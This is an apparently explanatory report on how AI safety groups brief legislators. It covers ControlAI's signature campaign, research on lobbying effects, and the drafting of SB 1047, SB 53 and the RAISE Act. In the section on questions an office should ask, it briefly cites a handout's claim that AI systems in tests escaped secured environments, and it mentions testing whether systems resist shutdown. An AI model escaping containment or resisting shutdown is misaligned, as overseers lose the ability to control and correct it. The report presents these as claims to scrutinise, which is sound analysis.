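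The long-running groups look slow partly because of how their recruitment rates are calculated. Dividing Results UK's present membership by 40 years understates its recruitment, since many past supporters must have left Parliament. The campaigns also asked for different things. Zero Hour asks parliamentarians to back a particular bill, which commits them to more than ControlAI's general call for regulation does, although the evaluation rates both requests as "high".

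The comparison has no control group. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI risk may already be worried about it, and some would have spoken up anyway. The evaluators acknowledge this but still consider ControlAI clearly the major contributor, because parliamentarians had made such strong statements only in Britain. One campaign in one country isn't enough evidence to show that the campaign caused the statements. ControlAI could test its effect by contacting a random half of a list of parliamentarians first and comparing the two halves' public statements before contacting the rest.

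The evaluation also leaves out the parliamentarians who declined or never replied. Miotti says the British campaign began with cold outreach to all lawmakers, and the 125 signatories are about 9 percent of them. Some of the rest were busy, but others may have had objections that another legislator's office would want to hear. The evaluation is fairly good evidence that a few people can collect signatures quickly, but much weaker evidence that their briefings changed anyone's mind.

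### What a signature shows

A parliamentarian who signs ControlAI's statement publicly agrees that superintelligence would threaten security and that the government should regulate the most powerful systems. The statement's sentence on extinction only reports what scientists and company heads have said, so someone who doubts the risk could accept it as accurate. Signatories therefore endorse less than the evaluation's phrase "recognising AI extinction risk" implies.

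The British statement also doesn't mention a ban, although *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) describes an international prohibition on superintelligence as necessary to ControlAI's mission. García Martínez says conversations moved towards prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Some signatories have since called for a ban, but the others may not agree.

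A signature also doesn't show how well the signer understands the subject. García Martínez advises against detailed pitches because parliamentarians need points they can remember and repeat to constituents. This is sensible for a short meeting, but a member can repeat that AI is "grown, not built" without being able to say what a regulator should measure. In Canada, one Bloc Québécois MP signed on behalf of the party's MPs, according to AI Governance Tracker, so that signature is even weaker evidence of what each of them knows.

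A member's later actions, such as answering a hostile question in committee or rejecting part of the group's proposal, are better evidence of understanding than a signature. The evaluation credits the campaign with 20 public statements on extinction risk. If each came from a different signatory, about one in six signatories made a statement.

### The 2023 meetings with congressional staff

Orpheus and hath describe an earlier, quieter effort in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. In May and June 2023, Orpheus, who was working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff. Orpheus had little policy experience, and one prominent specialist in AI governance advised against going. Sending a short email to technology aides was enough to get a full schedule of meetings.

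Orpheus met mostly with junior legislative aides, began by asking whether they had questions, and sought comments on a plan for licensing advanced AI. Aides wanted to know what a large language model was, how to deal with deepfakes, and how to regulate without losing to China. Many seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing or helping with legislation. Orpheus had not brought a draft bill, though many aides asked for one.

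Orpheus admits that aides would be too polite to say a meeting had wasted their time, and so looked for other signs that it had been useful. Some aides sent questions or unfinished proposals, and others made introductions, including two to members of Congress. Only about four aides both cared a great deal about extinction and were in a position to advance legislation. Orpheus thinks finding such people was probably most of the trip's value.

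Most of the benefit came from a few offices that were ready to put in work of their own, which is close to what the theory of legislative subsidy predicts. ControlAI's signature campaign requires much less work from a member's staff. An aide who sends a draft for comment has spent hours on it, so these drafts are a better sign of engagement than signatures, though harder to count.

The 2023 meetings took place when few offices had a view on AI. In a later review of the dialogue, Orpheus wrote that officials had since accepted AI's importance to national security. Orpheus advised newcomers to explain particular dangers clearly and to bring draft legal language or a specific request.

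### Blunt warnings and modest requests

Orpheus rarely made loss of human control the main subject of a meeting, and would emphasise it more next time. García Martínez thinks that people who believe humanity faces extinction don't help legislators by hiding that belief. Candour also helps legislators because they can't weigh a group's advice properly until they know what the group wants.

ControlAI's experience also suggests that advisers overestimate how much blunt language deters legislators. Staff and MPs who saw the draft statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. But the British signatories were only asking the government to keep a promise it had already made, so their number is weak evidence of how many members would endorse a ban. The Canadian campaign is a better test because it does seek a ban, and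 its 40-odd supporters show that some legislators will back one.

The case for modest requests starts from what legislatures are likely to pass. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) observes that most AI safety bills before Congress fall well short of a pause, except for one proposed ban on superintelligence, and that their wording is still open. One proposal would have the government license independent organisations to check AI models. According to ethanelasky, some draft conditions could exclude experienced nonprofit evaluators, for example by admitting only for-profit bodies. An office working on such a bill needs someone to spot that clause rather than give another warning about extinction.

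Modest measures also need less agreement. A legislator who thinks extinction very unlikely can still want companies to report serious incidents. And Orpheus, who favours directness, accepts that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct.

But a modest request can mislead a legislator's office if the group sees it as a first step and doesn't say so. It may also be too small for the danger. If ControlAI is right about superintelligence, a reporting rule would help the government learn about failures but wouldn't prevent the worst one. A group can pursue both the smaller measure and its final aim as long as it states that aim, explains what the smaller measure would achieve by itself, and lets the office support one without the other.

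### What an office should ask

An office can begin by asking how disputed each claim is. Alon Torres offers a kit for people visiting congressional offices, last updated in April 2026. Its tips are credited to "140+ congressional briefings", but those were García Martínez's meetings in Britain. The kit's handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, says that AI systems in safety tests have "already escaped secured environments". An aide should ask for the original report and find out what the researchers had told the system to do, how often it escaped and whether anyone has repeated the result. The handout also quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilisational catastrophe. That is one person's judgement, so the aide should ask what other experts estimate and why they differ.

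Warnings from company leaders need particular care. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that these leaders exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. García Martínez replies that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some company employees gave up large sums to speak freely. The suspicion persists, and Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asks what the companies stand to gain. Even if the leaders are sincere, their signatures on the 2023 statement don't show that they support ControlAI's remedy, so an office should ask which signatories support it.

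A legislator's office should also ask who disagrees, and have the group state the best opposing argument in words its critics would accept. Staff should then talk to at least one critic themselves. Critics may doubt that superintelligence is near, think a ban would be impossible to enforce, or expect regulation to do more harm than good. In October 2026, Canadian Affairs' *The case against AI regulation is stronger than it looks* called the case against heavy-handed rules "surprisingly compelling".

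A second opinion helps legislators only if it is independent of the first. One Canadian House of Commons committee heard from Connor Leahy and then from Gabriel Alfour, who told members that he had helped found ControlAI. Senate of Canada records list Leahy as ControlAI's United States director. A member who didn't know that both men had ties to ControlAI could have taken them for independent experts who had reached the same conclusion.

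Finally, the office should ask what would change the group's mind. García Martínez will change a minor part of the message after limited feedback but wants far more evidence before giving up a core part. Staff can ask what that evidence would be, such as whether the group would drop its demand for a ban if researchers found a reliable way to inspect a model's goals, or if outside testers repeatedly failed to make advanced systems resist shutdown. A group that names such a finding gives the office something to check later. If it can't name one, its explanation of the technology may still be sound, but staff should look elsewhere for advice on whether a ban is the right response.

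## What studies find about expert information and legislators' behaviour

ControlAI's signature count doesn't show how many parliamentarians were persuaded by a briefing and how many already agreed. Researchers can estimate this by assigning briefings at random, but such experiments are rare, partly because lobbyists have to give up choosing whom to approach.

### Four experiments with lobbyists

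Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists who agreed to this in two American state legislatures.

The first experiment took place in 2016 in a Southern state whose legislators have few staff. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned on veterans' issues. Chance assigned 24 members of the lower house to this advocate, with four of 16 pending veterans' bills to discuss with each, and the advocate met 22 of them in person. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a group of members interested in the subject, had another 29 members to brief with the same kind of information. The remaining 28 heard from neither. Camp and colleagues then checked which members cosponsored each bill, which means signing it publicly as a supporter. (A cosponsor is a legislator, unlike a sponsor in California.)

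The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a well-staffed, year-round legislature. In 2016 a private college's own lobbyist asked 210 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget, one for student aid and one for building grants. Every legislator got both requests, but for one item, chosen at random, the lobbyist also sent a one-page research report. This measured the effect of adding a report to a request. The lobbyist repeated the experiment with 206 legislators in 2017 and sent the report by post as well as by email. In 2018 the president of a trade association of colleges emailed about half of 196 legislators and did not contact the others.

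| Experiment | Outcome | Rate in comparison group | Estimated change, in percentage points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016, advocate | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | −1.2 | −5.3 to +2.9 |
| South, 2016, caucus staff member | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | +4.0 | −2.1 to +10.1 |
| North, 2016, college lobbyist | Tweeting support | 2.9% | −1.4 | −4.1 to +1.3 |
| North, 2017, college lobbyist | Tweeting support | 3.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to +2.4 |
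| North, 2018, association president | Tweeting support | 0% | 0 | not calculable |

The last column, calculated from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues published, shows which true effects are plausible given the data. None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, and legislators who received the college's report in both years tweeted no more than those who never received it.

### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

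The advocate could have raised cosponsorship by nearly three percentage points without the experiment detecting it. That would be about one extra cosponsor for every 35 times the advocate explained a bill, which would matter to a group one signature short of a majority.

By the usual rule, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. That is roughly six percentage points for the advocate, and four and five points for the college's two rounds. Because so few legislators tweeted, the college's report would have had to more than double the tweeting rate for the experiments to detect its effect reliably. In the 2018 experiment, nobody in either group tweeted. The published standard error of zero overstates the precision of that result, because even if the email had moved 3 percent of legislators to tweet, a group of 96 would still have produced no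 tweets about one time in twenty.

The experiments make large effects unlikely. Camp and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Grose and others (2022), in which lobbying legislative aides raised their legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner, not when it took place in the capitol building, so the information alone can't have been responsible. They also cite a study by Yan (2020), in which a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have made them more likely to.

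In contrast to these null results, the abstract of *The Limits of Lobbying* reports that the same policy information was influential when a legislative staff member provided it. In the raw figures, members cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills that the staff member had briefed them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the comparison group. But by chance, the staff member had been assigned a large share of the briefings on two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for that reduces the gain from ten percentage points to four, and the range of uncertainty includes zero. The gap of about five points between the staff member and the advocate is no more certain. On its own, this experiment doesn't show that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists.

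### When a caucus aide gave the briefings

An earlier experiment in the same legislature strengthens the case for staff briefings. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes briefing 76 legislators in person, each on four bills chosen at random from 16 on veterans' issues. Zelizer said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that legislators received a one-page research report on each bill and about 15 minutes of discussion. They cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had discussed and 8.1 percent of the others. The adjusted effect was five percentage points (range 1.6 to 8.4), or about 15 extra signatures across all the meetings.

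The average of the staff results from the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, is a gain of nearly five points. That is about six points better than the advocate's result, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. But the comparison is between two people. Zelizer gave the first round of briefings as the caucus's intern, and Camp and colleagues describe the staff member in the second round as the same person. If so, a co-author of the study was being compared with a campaigner, and the two may have differed in preparation and manner as well as in whom they worked for.

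Legislators also had unusually few other sources of advice on veterans' bills. The state had 579 registered lobbyists working for 737 groups, but none of them represented veterans, and the lower house had no veterans' committee. A short briefing probably adds less where legislators already hear from several sides.

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error. Legislators who heard about it in the briefing were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns against reading much into one bill selected after the fact, and only the result for votes was statistically significant. Still, it suggests that legislators used the briefings to judge bills rather than simply obliging the person briefing them. The bill's author had corrected the error before the vote, so some members may have been acting on outdated information. A group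 that criticises a draft should tell the same offices once the error is fixed.

Across all 16 bills, the briefings mostly influenced legislators who already tended to support the bill's author, and had little effect on those with little record of doing so. Rasmussen and Otjes (2024) found something similar in an experiment with elected politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands. Public opinion strongly affected how the politicians said they would vote, whereas interest groups only strengthened the positions of those who already leaned towards the groups' view.

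Zelizer also found that information spreads between legislators who share an office. Those who had not discussed a bill, but shared an office with someone who had, responded nearly 80 percent as strongly as those who attended a briefing. This happened only with bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members ask an officemate when they have to vote. In a third study, a cross-party caucus of first-term members chose bills by lot to discuss at its meetings. Discussion raised support for those bills, and it raised cosponsorship most among members of the party opposite the bill's author.

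### Source, timing or kind of decision

Research findings can also change what a government does. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini report experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs after seeing the results. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made those mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

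The difference in the type of decision probably explains much of the contrast with the American lobbyists. A mayor can order reminder letters, which are cheap and bring in money, whereas a state legislator who tweets about a college grant gains little and cannot deliver the grant alone. The source of the information also differed, since the researchers in Brazil were not promoting a tax policy, while the college lobbyist wanted money for the college.

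The caucus aide and the advocate discussed the same bills in the same session and asked for the same kind of support, so timing cannot explain why the aide did better. The remaining explanations are their different roles, the individuals themselves and chance. Timing may well explain, however, why lobbying appeared to have so little effect in all four of the lobbyists' experiments. Camp and colleagues point out that the text of the bills was largely settled by the time the lobbying took place, and that lobbyists may have more influence over what goes into a bill or whether it gets a hearing.

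### Help before a bill is written

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe randomly dividing 96 congressional offices into two groups in 2019. Trained staff asked each office in one group what it was working on in child and family policy, then matched it with researchers who could write briefs, testify or comment on draft language. The other offices received only publicly available research materials. The researchers learned the lobbying rules and did not lobby.

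Over the next six months, the assisted offices were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families. But they were 23 percent more likely to introduce one that drew on research, for instance by citing or calling for a study. They also valued research 7 percent more as a way of understanding issues, though not as a direct guide to particular decisions.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a legislative subsidy, because the offices said what they needed and put in their own time. Offices seem to want such help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices in an earlier pilot made 79 requests for evidence. Counting research terms is a weak measure of success, though, because a bill can cite a study inaccurately and the count doesn't show whether the policy would work. The helpers also had no bill of their own to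 promote, so the result may not carry over to an advocacy group that does.

### What congressional staff believe, and whom they trust

Much of the information that reaches legislators passes through their aides first. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked senior congressional staff what their constituents thought about policy and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Staff were often wrong. Those who had more contact with business and conservative groups, relative to liberal and mass-membership ones, were wrong more often. The groups may have misled them, but aides who already misjudged their constituents may also have chosen to have more contact with those groups. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

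The same survey included a list experiment, a way of asking about things people may not want to admit. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them. A randomly chosen half see one additional, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of respondents for whom that statement is true. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimated this way that 45 percent of senior staff had changed their opinion of legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. This result supports the exchange model more than the clean-air study did, but it doesn't show that the money changed the member's vote, or even the aide's advice.

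In *More than Mere Access* (2023), Furnas, LaPira and colleagues gave 436 congressional staff a hypothetical request and varied who made it, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Donors and lobbyists were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting. Staff were more willing to use information and recommend action when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology, and they tended to believe that such information reflected constituents' opinions. The effect was strongest among committed partisans. Staff might act differently when handling real requests. A 2016 field experiment by Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contributions did help people get access to congressional officials.

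An office may therefore need to be most careful in checking the AI safety groups it trusts. An aide who finds a group congenial is more likely to act on its analysis and to assume that voters agree with it. Good polling can correct that assumption. Butler and Nickerson (2011) found that legislators who received survey results from their own districts voted more in line with constituents' views. A national poll that a campaign group helped to run, like the one ControlAI uses in its briefings, is a poorer guide to those views, and staff should at least read its questions.

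### Why lobbying records are hard to interpret

Experiments cover few bills, so researchers also study lobbying as it normally happens. These studies are harder to interpret because lobbyists choose whom to lobby. Suppose 80 percent of the members who like a bill will vote for it whether or not they are lobbied, as will 20 percent of the other members. If a group lobbies only the members who like the bill, lobbied members will support it 60 percentage points more often than the rest, even though the lobbying changed no votes. If the group concentrates on reluctant members instead, the comparison can hide a real effect.

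*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations' positions on each bill are public. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, and opposition predicted failure better than support predicted success. Lobbying did not win votes on the committees that handled the bills. This fits the idea that groups have more influence over whether a bill moves than over how members vote on it. But there are other possible explanations, since groups may choose to lobby on bills that already have a real chance, and a badly written bill can attract opponents and fail because of its own faults.

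Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, tried to deal with selection using a statistical model of votes in Congress on the environment, health care and immigration. The model estimates how a member's vote relates to the number of groups lobbying that member for or against the bill, after allowing for the member's general outlook on the issue and how sharply the bill divides members along those lines. The effect was largest on health care, where 10 percent more groups lobbying for a bill raised a member's chance of supporting it by about 0.2 percentage points.

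Overall, those small nudges moved members towards opinion in their districts, mainly on environmental bills. Groups tend to lobby members whose voters already lean towards the group's position. When Serlin and You simulated votes with lobbying, district opinion correctly predicted 74.33 percent of them, against 74.30 percent without it. The difference is statistically detectable but tiny, so wholesale capture of votes looks unlikely, and lobbying seems to do little to improve representation.

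The model still assumes that groups don't target members who like or dislike a particular bill for reasons unrelated to their general outlook. Serlin and You found the same pattern after halving and doubling the estimated effect. Their data also represent AI safety groups poorly. Federal law doesn't require lobbyists to name the legislators they meet, so the study infers a connection when a group's lobbyist has given a legislator campaign money. A nonprofit whose staff make no contributions would hardly appear, and companies and business associations make up about 86 percent of the groups in the data.

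### What a subsidy should change

Most of this research measures whether legislators take a position by voting, cosponsoring or tweeting. Under the subsidy theory, expert help should instead affect how much work allied legislators do, which bills they take up and how those bills are written, so an experiment that finds no effect on cosponsorship is not evidence against the theory.

There is less evidence on those other outcomes, but it supports the theory more. The clean-air study found more effort, Butler and Miller found a link with the agenda, and Crowley and colleagues found a change in text. Serlin and You find that members lobbied more on an issue introduce more bills on it and get more of them passed. Heavy lobbying on other issues was associated with fewer bills on that issue. This association weakened when Serlin and You compared the same legislators over time, so it is only weak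 evidence of the crowding out that Hall and Deardorff worried about.

### Experiments and surveys on AI policy

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. Some emails offered expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A comparison group received only a description of the think tank. The journal version, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Whether the email stressed ethics or economic competition made no difference.

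Engagement here means clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. Legislators in states without AI laws engaged more, as did those in well-resourced legislatures. Mass emailing may therefore miss many of the offices that most need help. A good story can help a group gain access to an office, but it doesn't show how common the harm is or what a law should require.

Legislators' attitudes may have hardened since. For *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to study how a bipartisan issue can become partisan. If AI becomes partisan, the findings of Furnas and colleagues suggest that aides will increasingly accept or dismiss a group's analysis according to whose side they think it is on.

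None of these studies tests what happens when an AI safety group helps an office write a bill. A group that receives more requests for drafting help than it can meet could test this by choosing at random which offices to help. Independent reviewers could then compare the bills from both sets of offices without knowing which had received help, and ask the aides to explain the main clauses. This would measure the quality of the bills and how well the offices understand them, which a count of cosponsors cannot do.

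## Drafting bills: how a group's text becomes law

A group that drafts a bill makes choices that a legislator's office would otherwise make, such as which companies the law covers and who enforces it. The office, committees, opponents and the governor can still change those choices. California's SB 1047 of 2024 is a good example because its sponsors declared themselves at the outset and its text changed a great deal before Governor Newsom vetoed it.

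### What a sponsor does in California

A sponsored bill usually begins when a group takes an idea to a legislator, sometimes with draft wording. If the legislator agrees to author the bill, their office sends the proposal to the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft it. The lawyers' dealings with legislators are confidential, so outsiders can't compare what the group supplied with the lawyers' draft.

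After the author introduces the bill, the staff of each policy committee that hears it write an analysis. They ask the author's office for background, including the name of any sponsor, which the analysis normally lists. The sponsor collects letters of support, finds witnesses and helps the office answer objections. When a committee or an opponent wants an amendment, the sponsor works out how it would affect the bill. The author decides whether to accept the amendment, though a sponsor can withdraw its support if the bill changes too much. If both houses pass the bill, the sponsor lobbies the governor to sign it.

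Committee staff in California print sponsors' names, so researchers can count sponsored bills there much more easily than elsewhere. Mary Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) found that group-sponsored bills are common and pass more often than others. In a count published in the San Jose Mercury News in 2010, Karen de Sá found that outside interests sponsored 39 percent of the bills introduced in the 2007–08 session and 60 percent of those that became law. By those figures, a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to become law as one without a sponsor.

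Sponsored bills may pass more often partly because they are easier to pass, so the difference in pass rates doesn't mean sponsorship doubles a bill's chances. Many sponsors are professional associations or local governments that want a small correction to an existing law, which few people oppose. Suppose sponsorship has no effect, and 60 percent of these corrections and 20 percent of contested bills become law. If corrections make up 70 percent of sponsored bills but only 30 percent of the others, then 48 percent of sponsored bills will pass, compared with 32 percent of the others. Groups also look for legislators who are good at passing bills, and legislators turn down proposals they expect to fail. A sponsor's work probably does help some bills, as the theory of legislative subsidy predicts, but the difference in pass rates doesn't measure how much.

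### Who wrote the first text of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener outlined his AI safety proposal in September 2023 in SB 294, a bill that described future legislation but contained no rules. He introduced the full text as SB 1047 in February 2024. The press release announcing it, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

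Wiener did not say who wrote the text. In the press release, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, came closest to claiming authorship when she said she was pleased to see "youth input embedded in this landmark bill". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the bill Wiener's legislation and said the group was proud to support it.

The public documents establish that three groups sponsored SB 1047, but not which group wrote which clause. The sponsors' letters offer some clues. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, quotes Economic Security California on a section that required AI developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and not discriminate between customers. The Center for AI Safety wrote about catastrophic risks. Each sponsor may have shaped the part closest to its usual work. Encode and Wiener also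 defended the bill to the committee in nearly the same terms, saying that it covered only models costing at least $100 million, followed the leading companies' own practices and spared start-ups. They had evidently coordinated, but the similarity doesn't show who wrote the arguments first.

### What the bill required in spring 2024

The March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Wiener told the committee that the largest existing models had probably used about a tenth of that. The bill also covered models that used less computing but could be expected to perform similarly.

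Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous capabilities. These included helping someone make a weapon capable of causing mass casualties, or carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

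A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would receive the certificates, issue guidance and publish anonymised incident reports. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one.

The Senate Judiciary Committee found problems with the definitions. Its staff asked who would decide which performance tests counted as "commonly used", and Wiener promised to work on a clearer answer. The committee also rewrote the definition of artificial intelligence with "a variety of stakeholders, including the author". The analysis does not name those stakeholders alongside the new wording, so readers can't tell which outsiders contributed.

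The bill compared a model's performance with that of a model trained on 10^26 operations "in 2024". According to a footnote in the same analysis, an earlier round of drafting should have removed the words "in 2024", and Wiener agreed to take them out. Keeping the date would have fixed the standard at the 2024 level, and cheaper and cheaper models would have met it as training methods improved. Without the date, the natural comparison is with whatever the same amount of computing can produce at the time, so the standard rises. An office that missed the two words could have ended up regulating far smaller companies than it intended.

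### How committees and critics changed it

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In early June, Wiener added a minimum training cost of $100 million, after start-ups and developers of open models (which anyone may download and modify) complained that the law would soon cover ordinary companies as computing costs fell. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) then set out further changes. The committee moved the Frontier Model Division to another agency and placed it under a five-member board, with one seat each for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community. It let the division change the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum. It also required audits by accredited outside firms from 2028.

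The committee removed the exemption for developers who could rule out danger in advance. Every developer of a covered model would need a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The change made the bill stricter in one respect but simpler, because a company no longer had to certify the safety of a model it had not yet trained.

Wiener made the largest concessions in August. Anthropic had asked him to drop the new regulator and to punish companies mainly for causing harm rather than for breaking rules before any harm occurred. He adopted much of this and also addressed the concerns of open-source developers, who feared liability for modifying someone else's model.

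| | March 2024 | June 2024, as the Assembly committee amended it | August 2024, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | The same |
| Modified versions that counted as new models | No separate threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations or more | The same, and over $10 million in computing |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
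| Developer's main duty | Rule out dangerous capabilities or apply safeguards | Give reasonable assurance | Take reasonable care |
| Percentage fines | For any violation | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | No fixed requirement | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |

After the change to the fines, a company that skipped its tests but avoided a disaster would no longer face the largest ones. Anthropic had argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe precautions, and that companies would take care if they had to pay for disasters. Dropping the division saved the state money but left it without a specialised office to study the safety protocols. "Reasonable care" was a smaller concession than it may seem, because courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases.

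Wiener accepted changes from committees and from a company that the bill would regulate, so the sponsors did not control the text. The published versions show which changes he accepted but not why, so it is harder to tell how closely his own staff examined each one. The Future of Life Institute warned that CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill would create, might become dependent on donations from the companies the bill regulated, and asked for limits on private donors. The Senate staff quoted the warning and suggested stronger safeguards, but the June version still authorised private donations.

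Committee analyses are useful to an office because they include opponents' arguments as well as sponsors', but the analysts' judgements vary. Senate staff said the definition of a covered model "suffers from a lack of clarity". Two months later, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirements "are not onerous" and were the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. By then the committee was proposing its own rewrite, so its staff were partly assessing the committee's own work.

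### The veto

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. The sponsors urged Governor Newsom to sign it, and Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In the veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a company was using AI in a risky setting. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument in April, telling the Senate committee that smaller models could pose much greater risks than large ones. The sponsors' answer was that training a model with more computing power tends to make it more capable at everything, including things its developer hasn't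 thought to test. This did not persuade Newsom, and five months of amendments had dealt with the regulator and the fines without changing the bill's basic approach.

### What SB 53 did differently

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help California develop rules for AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess their models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They did not endorse a particular bill.

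Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first covered whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July, after the final report, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. This time they worked from expert recommendations that the governor had commissioned, so Wiener's office could cite the experts' reasons for the main provisions, including incident reporting, without relying on the sponsors' word.

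SB 53 also requires less than SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A weak plan is legal as long as the developer publishes it, follows it and doesn't mislead anyone about it. Supporters expect publicity to discourage weak plans, but the state can't reject a plan for being inadequate.

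The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that addressed the start-ups' complaint more directly than one based on training cost. The bill created no new regulator, and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped them before the final vote, even though the experts had recommended outside assessment. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

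The bill was milder this time, its revenue threshold protected small companies, and one leading developer supported it. Any of these changes might have been enough to persuade the governor, so the expert report may not deserve the credit. The outside drafting is no more visible than it was in 2024. The official record again identifies the sponsors, and comparing SB 53 with the experts' report shows where many of the ideas came from, but not who turned them into clauses.

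### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, a bill's "sponsor" is the legislator who introduces it, and its official papers have no standard place to name an outside group. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in 2025. Encode and the Secure AI Project publicly supported it, but that doesn't show that either group drafted it. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked as a software engineer, so his office was better able than most to write or check technical clauses itself.

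The version the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on training and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to pass a second bill amending it. New York governors often negotiate changes this way. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from SB 53, dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines. They kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53's and added an office to oversee the law.

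| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
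| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Federal preemption, which several drafts in Congress in 2026 proposed, could override parts of both laws.

New York borrowed so much of SB 53 that its law now includes wording California's sponsors helped produce. Someone reading only the New York papers would have no reason to connect that wording with them. The governor's staff and legislative leaders settled the changes in private, so the published texts show what each side gave up but not who proposed each change. An outsider can therefore learn more about this law's origins by comparing its wording with California's than by looking for a list of drafters.

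### The British shutdown amendment

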